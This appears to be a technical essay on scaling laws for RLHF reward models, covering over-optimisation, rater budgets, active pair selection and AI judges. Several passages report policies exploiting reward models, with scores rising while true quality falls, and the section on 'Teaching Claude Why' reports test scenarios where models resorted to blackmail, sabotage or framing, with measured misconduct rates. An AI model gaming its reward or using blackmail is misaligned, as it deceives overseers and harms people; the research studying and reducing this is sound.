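Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, and base 10 would make the gains less than half as large, but elsewhere it gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. Doubling the data therefore adds 0.015 × 0.69, or about 1.0 percentage point, close to the figure for summaries. Doubling the model's size adds only 0.5 points, much less than in the earlier study.

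For a reward model with 100 billion parameters, the formula gives the following requirements.

| Accuracy | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 72% | 80,000 |
| 73% | 156,000 |
| 75% | 590,000 |
| 80% | 17 million |

The last row is probably out of reach, because no model can predict labels better than the raters' own consistency allows. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of 320 pairs. The earlier conversion from agreement to reliability puts each group at about 75.5%, a level that the formula reaches at about 800,000 comparisons. (The sample seems to have been harder than average, so the true ceiling may be somewhat higher.)

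One point per doubling of the data is a reasonable first guess for a new dataset, but the formula does not always hold. Bai and colleagues estimated the effect of data from learning curves at a fixed learning rate, instead of training a separate, well-tuned model for each amount. When they trained on the summary comparisons from the 2020 study, results changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted. On WorldPM's subjective tests, more comparisons brought no improvement.

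### When the policy outruns its reward model

A reward model's accuracy doesn't show how long a policy can train against it before over-optimisation, where the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers judged summaries from policies trained against a reward model to different degrees. Light training improved the summaries, but under the heaviest training, the reward model's predictions went against the labellers' preferences.

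Measuring this curve precisely would take a great many human labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labeller with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without error. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the original model's score as the true reward.

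They used PPO and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to give the answers it gives. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is about $\log n - 1$. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the true reward followed

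$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation cuts into it. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

For best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 (invented values), the peak is 1.25 at a $K$ of about 6. Lowering $\beta$ by a fifth raises the peak to 1.56 and moves it to a $K$ of about 10. A better reward model thus allows more optimisation and makes each step more useful.

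Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed too irregularly with the amount of data to fit a formula. The clearest result was that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and repeating the data didn't help.

| Training data | Loss on held-out pairs | Improvement over guessing |
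|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The last two rows have the same number of training steps, so the models needed more information rather than more training. This is consistent with the reward model's noise scale being in the thousands at the start. At that scale, the average gradient over 2,000 comparisons would be mostly noise, and further passes over the same comparisons would keep moving the model in the same wrong direction.

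The true reward can fall only if errors in the scores get worse as the policy moves away from the answers in the comparisons. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better from data in which none was too long. Purely random errors can't explain the fall. If the errors are independent of quality, normally distributed and as variable as the true differences, half of any increase in the score is real, however high the score goes.

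### More data for the reward model, more for the policy

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of scaling up preference training. The reward models learned from both human preferences and automatic checks of mathematics and code, and most of the tests covered reasoning.

In experiments on mathematics problems with known answers, more data improved the reward model. The experiments varied the number of problems up to 11,000 and the number of solutions per problem from 5 to 40. For the same total number of solutions, using more problems worked better than using more solutions per problem. Similarly, the 36 comparisons from one InstructGPT ranking provide far less evidence than 36 independent comparisons would.

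More training data for the policy helped much less. Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts, and the reward kept rising, but most test results levelled off early. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, training raised average reasoning scores by 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and by 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. They call this inverse scaling, though a larger policy also starts closer to the maximum score.

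On a test of general preferences, the smaller reward model produced better policies than the larger one. The suggested explanation is that the larger model overfitted noise in the preference data. If so, some advice from the reasoning experiments, such as using a bigger reward model, may not apply to general preferences.

### Selection from a list of answers

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, gives the missing formula for how the result depends on the number of comparisons. It treats preference training as selection from a large collection of possible answers, where the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer buys $M$ comparisons without knowing which answers are good or which prompt will come up. The policy then uses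 the comparisons to pick a suitable answer, but on average it can't move further than $K$ from a starting policy that ignores quality.

Let $\Delta$ be the average gain in quality over the starting policy. The three MIT researchers prove that

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

and that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves roughly

$$\Delta \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

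For large $M$ and $K$, the two expressions differ by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Up to constants, the gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

The minimum means that either data or optimisation can limit the result. If $K$ is smaller than the logarithm, extra comparisons don't help. If it is larger, moving the policy further brings no improvement and risks over-optimisation. This may be why the policies of Hou and colleagues levelled off, since longer training raised $K$ but left the reward model's data unchanged. The best $K$ is about $\log(pM)$. With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, that is about 7, which corresponds to best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ around 2,700.

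### Why the gain grows so slowly

The proof starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. In this model the policy has no information about any other answer, so it can't do better than the best of those $2pM$.

The best of many normal draws rises very slowly with their number. On average, the best of 10 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. To get a formula, let $Z$ be the quality of the best compared and suitable answer, measured from the mean and counted as zero if there is nothing above average. For any positive $t$,

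$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le (1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest term by the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}/\sigma$, where it equals the data limit in the theorem. A standard divergence inequality gives the same expression with $K$ in place of the logarithm, so the corresponding limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

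Comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers can bring a policy close to this limit. With 10,000 comparisons, that ranks 141 answers completely, and the policy picks the best suitable one. The same number of comparisons could include up to 20,000 answers, but the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of answers, and ranking only 141 halves that logarithm. If every answer suits the prompt and $K$ is unlimited, the best possible gain from 10,000 comparisons lies between about 2.6 and 4.0 standard deviations.

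### A test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced human raters. It judged 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat site, and no answer appeared in more than one pair. Reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were then trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

The researchers tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. They used best-of-$n$ and recorded the highest true gain at any $n$. They then fitted these peaks in four ways, each time using a constant plus a multiple of a different function of $M$. The table shows the share of the variation that each fit explains.

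| Reward model and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, error-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

In the noisy runs, labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. An idealised form of reinforcement learning, which reweights sampled answers by their scores, gave similar fits.

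The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. The two fit equally well for the smallest reward model. Statistical tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger models when the labels are error-free, but the difference is small.

Runs with more data also had more training. Each run made one pass through its data, using 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement may come from the extra updates rather than the extra information. Gao and colleagues checked for this by repeating their data, but only between 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons.

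### What it would take to double the gain

Ignoring constants, and assuming that $K$ isn't the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires

$$\sqrt{\log M'} = 2\sqrt{\log M}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log M' = 4\log M \qquad \text{and} \qquad M' = M^4.$$

A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need $10^{16}$, more than a million for every person alive, and $K$ would also have to quadruple. Smaller improvements are more realistic.

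| Increase in gain | Comparisons needed, starting from 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3.7% | 20,000 |
| 10% | 69,000 |
| 20% | 575,000 |
| 50% | 1 billion |
| 100% | $10^{16}$ |

The fourth power is only a rough guide, because constants inside the logarithm matter a great deal. If only 1% of answers suit a prompt, the gain depends on $\log(0.01M)$, and doubling the gain takes $10^{10}$ comparisons instead of $10^{16}$. The fitted curves also include a constant that the simple law lacks.

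Repeating the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons on the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, or 150 million on the $\log M$ curve, which fits almost as well. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair reported for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, even 150 million would cost $15 million to $105 million. Repeating the improvement would therefore be expensive on either curve.

### Why label noise leaves the shape alone

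The upper limit in the theorem depends only on how many answers the comparisons involve, not on how accurate the labels are, so it applies to careless and perfect raters alike.

To prove the matching lower limit, the researchers again compare every pair in a group of answers, but rank each answer by its share of wins. With 10,000 comparisons, each of the 141 answers is compared 140 times, and chance shifts its share of wins by about 4 percentage points. With a million comparisons, each of 1,414 answers is compared 1,413 times, and the shift falls to about 1.3 points. As $M$ grows, only answers of nearly equal quality are still likely to be ranked in the wrong order, and confusing them barely reduces the gain. Noise lowers the guaranteed gain at any given $M$, but the gain still grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

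A rough calculation shows that label noise can have little effect on the gain. If noise makes each of $M$ comparisons worth only $1/c$ of a perfect one, $\log M$ becomes $\log M - \log c$. Raters who are right 84% of the time need about 2.8 comparisons to supply one bit, which lowers the gain from 100,000 comparisons by about 5%. Raters who are right 55% of the time need 138 comparisons per bit, which lowers it by about a quarter.

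Averaging still can't remove mistakes that raters share. The experiment also averaged noise differently from the proof. Each answer appeared in only one pair, so the reward model could cancel mistakes only by learning features that many answers share.

### People and follow-up questions

The law hasn't been tested on human judgements. A 70-billion-parameter model judged the answers by one consistent standard, and even the noisy labels were random variations on its scores. Human raters disagree about what makes an answer good, and it's unclear what true reward policies should aim for. Both optimisation methods only selected or reweighted existing answers, so no policy was trained.

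The developer also fixed all the comparisons in advance. Choosing each pair based on earlier results could work better. With error-free labels, a knockout tournament would find the best of 10,001 answers in 10,000 comparisons, the same number used to rank 141 answers.

The most questionable assumption is that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. If that were true, a reward model would be useless for answers no one had compared. Real reward models can generalise, so the theorem's upper limit doesn't strictly apply to them. The main evidence for the law is the fitted curves.

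### A power law without human labels

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, report a law by which a method called POLAR seems to improve faster. The reward model first learns to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model. Each training example has two answers from one model and one from another, and the reward model learns to score the matching pair higher. Software can produce any number of these examples. The largest POLAR model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of such examples.

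In trials with five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on this task followed

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425} \qquad \text{and} \qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ the amount of computation. Neither formula contains a number of human labels, and $L$ measures how well the model tells other models apart, not how well it predicts human preferences. The power law therefore doesn't contradict the logarithmic one. It isn't fast either. Doubling the computation lowers the loss by 2.3%, and halving the loss would take about 600 million times as much computation.

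POLAR still needs human rankings after this first stage. Without them, the model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted human preferences with 66.3% accuracy, about as well as a simple measure of text similarity. Training on 150,000 human rankings of three answers each raised its accuracy to 74.0%.

Dou and colleagues also measured how results changed when the same 150,000 rankings were prepared differently. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against several 1.8-billion-parameter reward models and averaged its scores on 20 tests.

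| Reward model | Average score of the policy |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 56.5 |
| Conventional | 57.6 |
| With a reference answer to compare against | 59.5 |
| With a reference answer and POLAR's first stage | 62.6 |

The gain over the untrained policy rose from 1.1 to 6.1 points without any additional human rankings. Some of that increase came from the reference answers, which stronger language models had written. But training the policy to imitate those answers directly left its average score at 56.4.

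## Dividing a fixed budget of human judgement

Doubling the number of comparisons improves a reward model only a little, so it matters how a developer uses the raters' time. The developer has to decide how many people judge each pair, which pairs they judge, and whether they only pick a winner or also write something down. A short calculation mostly answers the first question. The evidence on the other two is patchier, and much of it comes from simulated raters.

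### How many raters per comparison

Suppose that a developer prepares $n$ comparisons and has $m$ people label each one. Let $A$ be the gradient variance between comparisons, which would remain even if the labels contained no noise. Let $L$ be the variance that label noise adds to a single label. Averaging $m$ independent labels divides $L$ by $m$ but doesn't change $A$, so the average gradient has the variance

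$$\frac{1}{n}\left(A + \frac{L}{m}\right).$$

If it costs $c_0$ to prepare a comparison and $c_1$ to get one label, a budget $C$ pays for $n = C/(c_0 + m c_1)$ comparisons. The variance is then

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(A + \frac{L}{m}\right)(c_0 + m c_1) = \frac{1}{C}\left(A c_0 + L c_1 + A c_1 m + \frac{L c_0}{m}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One rises with $m$ and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

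$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{L\,c_0}{A\,c_1}}.$$

The number of raters $m$ must be a positive whole number. Comparing $m = 1$ with $m = 2$ directly shows that a second label is worth collecting only if $L c_0 / (A c_1)$ is greater than 2.

In the invented reward model with many features, $L/A$ is about $4q(1-q)/(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the probability that a rater is right. The ratio is about 1.2 for raters as reliable as InstructGPT's and about 24 for raters who are right 60% of the time.

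Suppose it costs $0.01 to generate a pair of ordinary chat answers and $0.40 to label it, which is the middle of the range in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. With $L/A = 1.2$, $m^*$ is 0.17, so one label per pair is best. If instead an expert writes a realistic task and two AI agents work on it, at a total cost of $20, and a specialist charges $5 to judge the results, $m^*$ rises to 2.2. The table shows the variance for the same budget, relative to one label per comparison.

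| Labels per comparison | Chat answers, 84% right | Agent tasks, 84% right | Agent tasks, 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 4.98 | 1.43 | 0.38 |

For a fixed budget, collecting three labels per chat comparison, a common practice, nearly doubles the variance. Repeated labels are worthwhile when the material is expensive compared with the judging, and they help much more when raters are close to guessing. For chat answers, a second label would be worth buying only if raters' accuracy fell to about 55%.

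The calculation applies to one moment in training. As the reward model learns, its average error on each pair shrinks, which lowers $A$ and favours repeated labels. For chat answers this hardly matters, because even with $A = 0$, repeated labels could save only the cost of preparing new pairs, about 2% of the budget. Developers also need some repeated labels to measure how often raters agree.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested a similar choice on the task of predicting how a panel of human raters would vote on the emotions in dialogue. On three datasets, a second extra label on an item improved the predictions only 32 to 38% as much as the first. In all 15 settings, spreading a fixed number of labels over all items worked better than concentrating them on a few, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

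### Cheap scores or careful ones

The same choice arises when people score a policy's rollouts directly. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, ask whether a developer should buy many cheap, noisy scores or fewer careful ones. Let $c$ be the cost of scoring one rollout and $\sigma^2(c)$ the variance of the random error in the score. With a budget $B$, the developer can score $B/c$ rollouts. They prove that the score errors add at most

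$$\frac{D}{B}\,c\,\sigma^2(c)$$

to the variance of the REINFORCE gradient, where $D$ doesn't depend on the cost. The best price per rollout by this measure is the one that makes $c\,\sigma^2(c)$ smallest.

Whether to buy many cheap scores or fewer careful ones depends on how quickly accuracy improves with price. Suppose the error variance is proportional to $c^{-p}$, where $c$ is the price of scoring one rollout. If $p$ is 2, paying twice as much per rollout cuts the variance to a quarter and halves the number of rollouts, so the added noise halves and the developer should buy the most careful scores available. If $p$ is ½, the same change increases the added noise by 41%, so the cheapest scores are best. If $p$ is 1, the price makes no difference. This is the case when the developer averages independent raters, because twice as many raters cost twice as much and halve the variance. If some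 of the error remains however much the developer pays, cheap scores are again better.

This optimum leaves out the noise from sampling the answers, which would remain with perfect scores. Let $V$ be the variance per rollout from that source. The total to minimise is then $c\,(V + D\sigma^2(c))$, and for $p$ above 1 it is smallest when

$$D\,\sigma^2(c) = \frac{V}{p-1}.$$

With $p = 2$, the developer should stop paying for more careful scores once scoring adds no more noise than sampling does. With $p = 1$, the cheapest scores are now strictly best, unless each rollout also has a fixed cost, in which case the formula for raters per comparison applies. Because long answers make $V$ large, these results favour cheaper scores than the original optimum does.

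Timor and colleagues' experiments, in which none of the rewards came from people, concern how to divide a budget between data for learning how an environment responds to actions and data for learning rewards. They don't test the choice between cheap and careful scores. In an artificial control task, ten times as much data cut the squared error of the learned reward by 89%, but cut the squared error of the predicted next state by only 22%. The researchers' formula for the best split was accurate to about 5% in simple nonlinear examples when they measured how sensitive the outcome was to each kind of error. When they used worst-case constants, which are easier to obtain, the formula was typically wrong by a factor of about 2,000.

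Timor and colleagues also prove that more rollouts can't remove a systematic error in the scores. In an invented example, the true gradient has length 1. Careful scores cost $1 each, have a variance of 1,000 per rollout and are unbiased. Cheap scores cost $0.05 each, have a variance of 4,000 per rollout and add a fixed error of length 0.3 to the gradient estimate.

| Budget | Squared error, careful scores | Squared error, cheap scores |
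|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| $10,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| $100,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The biased scores are a much better purchase with $1,000 but a worse one above about $9,000, and their squared error never falls below 0.09, however much you spend.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Many comparisons teach a reward model nothing because it could already predict the rater's choice. In active selection, the developer generates more pairs than raters can judge and sends them only the pairs whose labels should be most informative.

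A reward model's prediction of 50% doesn't show whether a pair is worth labelling. The model may not have learned which answer people prefer, or it may have learned that the two are equally good, in which case the label is a coin flip. One way to distinguish these cases is to train several reward models from different random starting values. If five models all predict 50%, this suggests the pair is a toss-up. If they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is the same, but a label would show which of them are wrong.

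Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used this idea at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks, attached to one shared language model, predicted the preference for every pair, and the software chose the pair on which the predictions varied most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

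With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched conventional training on 200,000. The labels came from a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, with random variation added according to the Bradley-Terry model. Selection doesn't explain all of the tenfold reduction in labels, because the conventional method collected all its answers from the original policy, while the new one updated the policy and reward model after every 64 labels. Updating this often normally makes performance collapse after a while, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal.

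They also predict that a million labels would match a billion under conventional training. This thousandfold gain is much less well supported than the tenfold one, because it comes from extending a fitted curve to 5,000 times the largest conventional run. They say earlier work on active selection reported savings of two to five times.

A different rule selects pairs of answers with a large gap in quality, because their labels are less noisy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models answered each prompt, and the software picked one answer that was probably good and one that was probably bad. Another language model then labelled the pair. Models trained on the resulting datasets performed as well as or better than models trained on conventionally built ones, with as little as one sixth of the data.

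*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges. It selected prompts on which the policy was uncertain and pairs with a large gap in the score that DPO implies. This gave no consistent advantage over random pairs and made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. Selection helped only where training was unstable. One model with 2 billion parameters lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general tests when trained on random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but almost none when trained on selected pairs.

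Both Melikidze and colleagues and Oh and colleagues looked for large gaps, so the selection rule probably doesn't explain their different results. The source of the answers may explain them. Thirty models of very different ability produce many pairs with a clear winner, whereas answers from one policy are much alike and provide fewer such pairs to select. Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own answers are already informative enough for random selection to do well, but they tested only one selection method.

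There is little evidence so far from real raters that active selection helps. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mostly used simulated control tasks with error-free artificial labels. With crowdsourced human labels, none of the active methods beat its own random version. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), where a reward model trained on human preferences provided the labels, a rival active method did worse than random selection on one of the language models. However, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over existing methods on real preference datasets.

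Active selection may be harder with human raters than with simulated ones. A simulated rater applies one standard, so when several reward models rank a pair differently, more labels will settle which option is better. Human raters may disagree about that pair because some value brevity and others detail. Active selection could then use much of the budget on questions that have no single answer.

### What a minute of a rater's time buys

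A comparison is quick but contains very little information. Longer forms of feedback contain more, but the extra information may not be worth the time. Apparently no study has timed all the common formats on the same answers. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), raters took 45 seconds to choose between two answers and 53 seconds to rate the pair on a five-point scale. Only five people used each format, so the difference may be due to the raters as much as the format.

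Rankings save time because raters read each answer only once. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read an answer and 10 seconds to decide between two. A single comparison then takes 50 seconds, so a rater makes 1.2 per minute. Ranking four answers takes about five decisions and 130 seconds, and by the earlier formula the ranking is equivalent to 3.6 independent comparisons, or 1.7 per minute. Ranking nine answers takes about 370 seconds and is equivalent to 10.8 comparisons, which is hardly better per minute than ranking four. Longer rankings also cover fewer prompts in the same time, so three to five answers seems reasonable.

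A rater doesn't need to judge every pair to produce a good ranking. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had an AI model compare 50 paintings and found that 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs gave almost the same order as all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.986. If raters need only the best answer, a knockout takes even fewer comparisons. Finding the best of eight answers takes seven comparisons in three rounds. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends choosing the best of many answers when human labels are scarce, and of fewer when labels are cheap. It gives the number of comparisons for $N$ answers as $\log_2 N$, but that is the number of rounds.

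The table extends the calculation to written feedback. The six minutes for a critique come from *PERSONAJUDGE*, where people explained their choices aloud. The times for rubrics and demonstrations are assumptions.

| Feedback | Time for one | Yield per minute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50 seconds | 1.2 choices, about 0.4 bits | Doesn't show what decided the choice |
| Ranking of four | 130 seconds | Worth 1.7 comparisons | One prompt and one person's taste |
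| Critique | 6 minutes | One sixth of an explained choice | Training needs a way to use the text |
| Rubric | 20 minutes | 50 scores, if an AI judge applies it to 1,000 answers | A missing criterion distorts every score |
| Demonstration of 300 tokens | 15 minutes | 20 next-token targets | Includes the writer's wording and limits |

A critique must provide as much information as about seven comparisons to justify the time it takes. At 84% reliability, seven comparisons provide 2.5 bits. Pointing to the one faulty sentence among twenty could provide up to 4.3 bits, so a critique that locates a mistake can easily justify its time. It also identifies the tokens at fault, which could remove much of the training noise that comes from spreading one score over a whole answer. A critique that only calls an answer "a bit vague" provides neither benefit.

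A rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer, could stretch a fixed budget of human judgement the furthest, because people write it once and software can then apply it to any number of answers. But if the rubric omits a criterion, the omission affects every score, which produces a systematic bias rather than the noise that comes from individual raters occasionally overlooking that criterion.

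Demonstrations provide the most targets, but most of their information concerns wording. They are most useful when the policy can't yet produce a good answer, because raters then have only bad ones to compare. Once the policy improves, people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies a related split, in which a preference between two AI outputs costs 1 and a preference plus the true answer costs more. It divides the budget between the two.

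### Labels from AI judges

A language model can compare two answers for a fraction of a cent, so many developers now use AI judges for most of their labels. Averaging enough cheap labels removes random noise as well as using expensive ones does. But copies of the same judge make the same mistakes, and judges trained on similar data probably make similar ones. By the earlier formula for correlated tokens, ten judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure) are equivalent to only 1.8 independent judges, and adding more judges at that correlation can't raise this above 2.

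Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a case of shared error at Anthropic. They wanted to train Claude, the company's AI model, on examples of good behaviour in ethical dilemmas, and used two automatic filters to discard bad examples. A language model with specific instructions worked somewhat. Anthropic's RLHF preference model did worse, they think because it shared Claude's poor sense of what was appropriate in such situations.

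Evaluating a policy with the same judge model used to train it hides these errors. When Oh and colleagues trained policies against a weak judge, the policies won more than 90% of the comparisons scored by that judge, but their accuracy on general tests sometimes fell by more than 10 points.

People can correct an AI judge if both label some of the same pairs. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's answers. The AI judge labels very many pairs, people label a sample of them, and the developer uses the sample to estimate and subtract the judge's error. If the judge and the people each choose either side about half the time and agree on a share $a$ of pairs, this reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction $(2a-1)^2$.

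| Agreement between AI judge and rater | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 72.6%, as among InstructGPT's labellers | 20% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |

An AI judge that agrees with raters as often as they agree with each other can replace only a fifth of the human labels if the result has to be free of the judge's bias. If raters are right 84% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with them on only 84% of pairs, so it could replace at most about 45% of the labels. Developers report much larger reductions because they accept some bias.

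Another approach is to send people only the labels that look wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025) has one AI model label the data and a second pass flag likely mistakes for people to check. If the flags were perfect, people would only have to check a share of items equal to the AI's error rate. The flags missed some mistakes, but checking an extra 10% of items nearly closed the resulting gap in four of six datasets. This approach is harder to use with preference data, because there is no correct answer to check against and the AI model is unlikely to flag the errors it is most confident about.

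*Skywork-Reward-V2* combined the two sources on a large scale. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in all. Pairs that the team curated with the help of human labels steadily improved the reward model, whereas adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial human-checked set gave almost no improvement.

### Guidance written as text

People can also write down what they want and let the model learn it by predicting text, which gives training a target at every token. *Teaching Claude Why* provides the most detailed evidence. Anthropic had written a constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. In the tests, which used fictional situations, the model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

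Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on about 30 million tokens of examples in which the assistant behaved well in situations very similar to the tests. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%.

A quite different dataset achieved the same result with 3 million tokens. Each example shows a user facing a dilemma and the assistant giving advice based on the constitution. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automatic audit than the models trained on near-copies of the tests. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

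Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, neither of which resembled the tests. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Documents worked better than questions and answers with the same content, at least for helping the models remember facts about the constitution.

AI models wrote nearly all of this training text, so people contributed mainly the constitution and the design of the process. This uses their time very efficiently if the constitution is right. The 28-fold difference between the two datasets also fits the earlier point that some tokens concern the goal much more than others. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare an hour spent writing principles with an hour spent making comparisons, and they measured results with automatic tests rather than human preferences.

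Later experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. This is compatible with the May experiments, because explanations and principles may generalise better than demonstrations, as they did there, and still not generalise well enough. Human judgements are therefore still needed, and written guidance makes them more valuable as tests, especially in situations unlike those in the training text.

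### A budget for one reward model

Suppose a developer has $40,000 for human judgements of chat answers. If each label costs $0.40 and takes 50 seconds, the budget buys 100,000 labels, which take about 1,390 hours to produce.

| Human work | Pairs | Labels per pair | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot to measure agreement | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | $1,200 |
| Training, answers from the starting policy | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | $20,000 |
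| Training, answers from the improved policy | 35,000 | 1 | 35,000 | $14,000 |
| Held-out test of the reward model | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | $2,400 |
| Three checks of the policy against its starting point | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | $2,400 |

The pilot measures agreement to within about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to calculate $L/A$ and confirm that one label per pair is the right choice. If the developer collected three labels for every training pair, the 85,000 training labels would cover only 28,000 pairs and be about as informative as 45,000 pairs with one label each. If each doubling of single-label comparisons adds one percentage point of accuracy, accuracy would be nearly one point lower.

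The second round of training pairs comes from the improved policy, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. The held-out test has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect a gain as large as that from quadrupling the data, but probably not one as large as that from a 50% increase. The developer could try active selection on part of the first round and keep random selection unless the difference is clear. Each check of the policy uses 2,000 pairs and measures its win rate to within about 2 points.

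The machine's share is a separate account. Assume that one answer costs $0.002 to generate.

| Machine work | Answers | Cost of generating them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot and held-out pairs | 14,000 | $28 |
| 16 candidates for each training pair | 1,360,000 | $2,720 |
| Policy training, 250 updates of 1,024 rollouts | 256,000 | $512 |
| Pairs for checking the policy | 12,000 | $24 |

This table excludes the cost of computing the updates and training the reward model. Doubling the policy's batch size would add $512 to the table's total without increasing human costs. Having people score the 256,000 rollouts at $0.40 each would cost about $102,000, more than twice the entire human budget.

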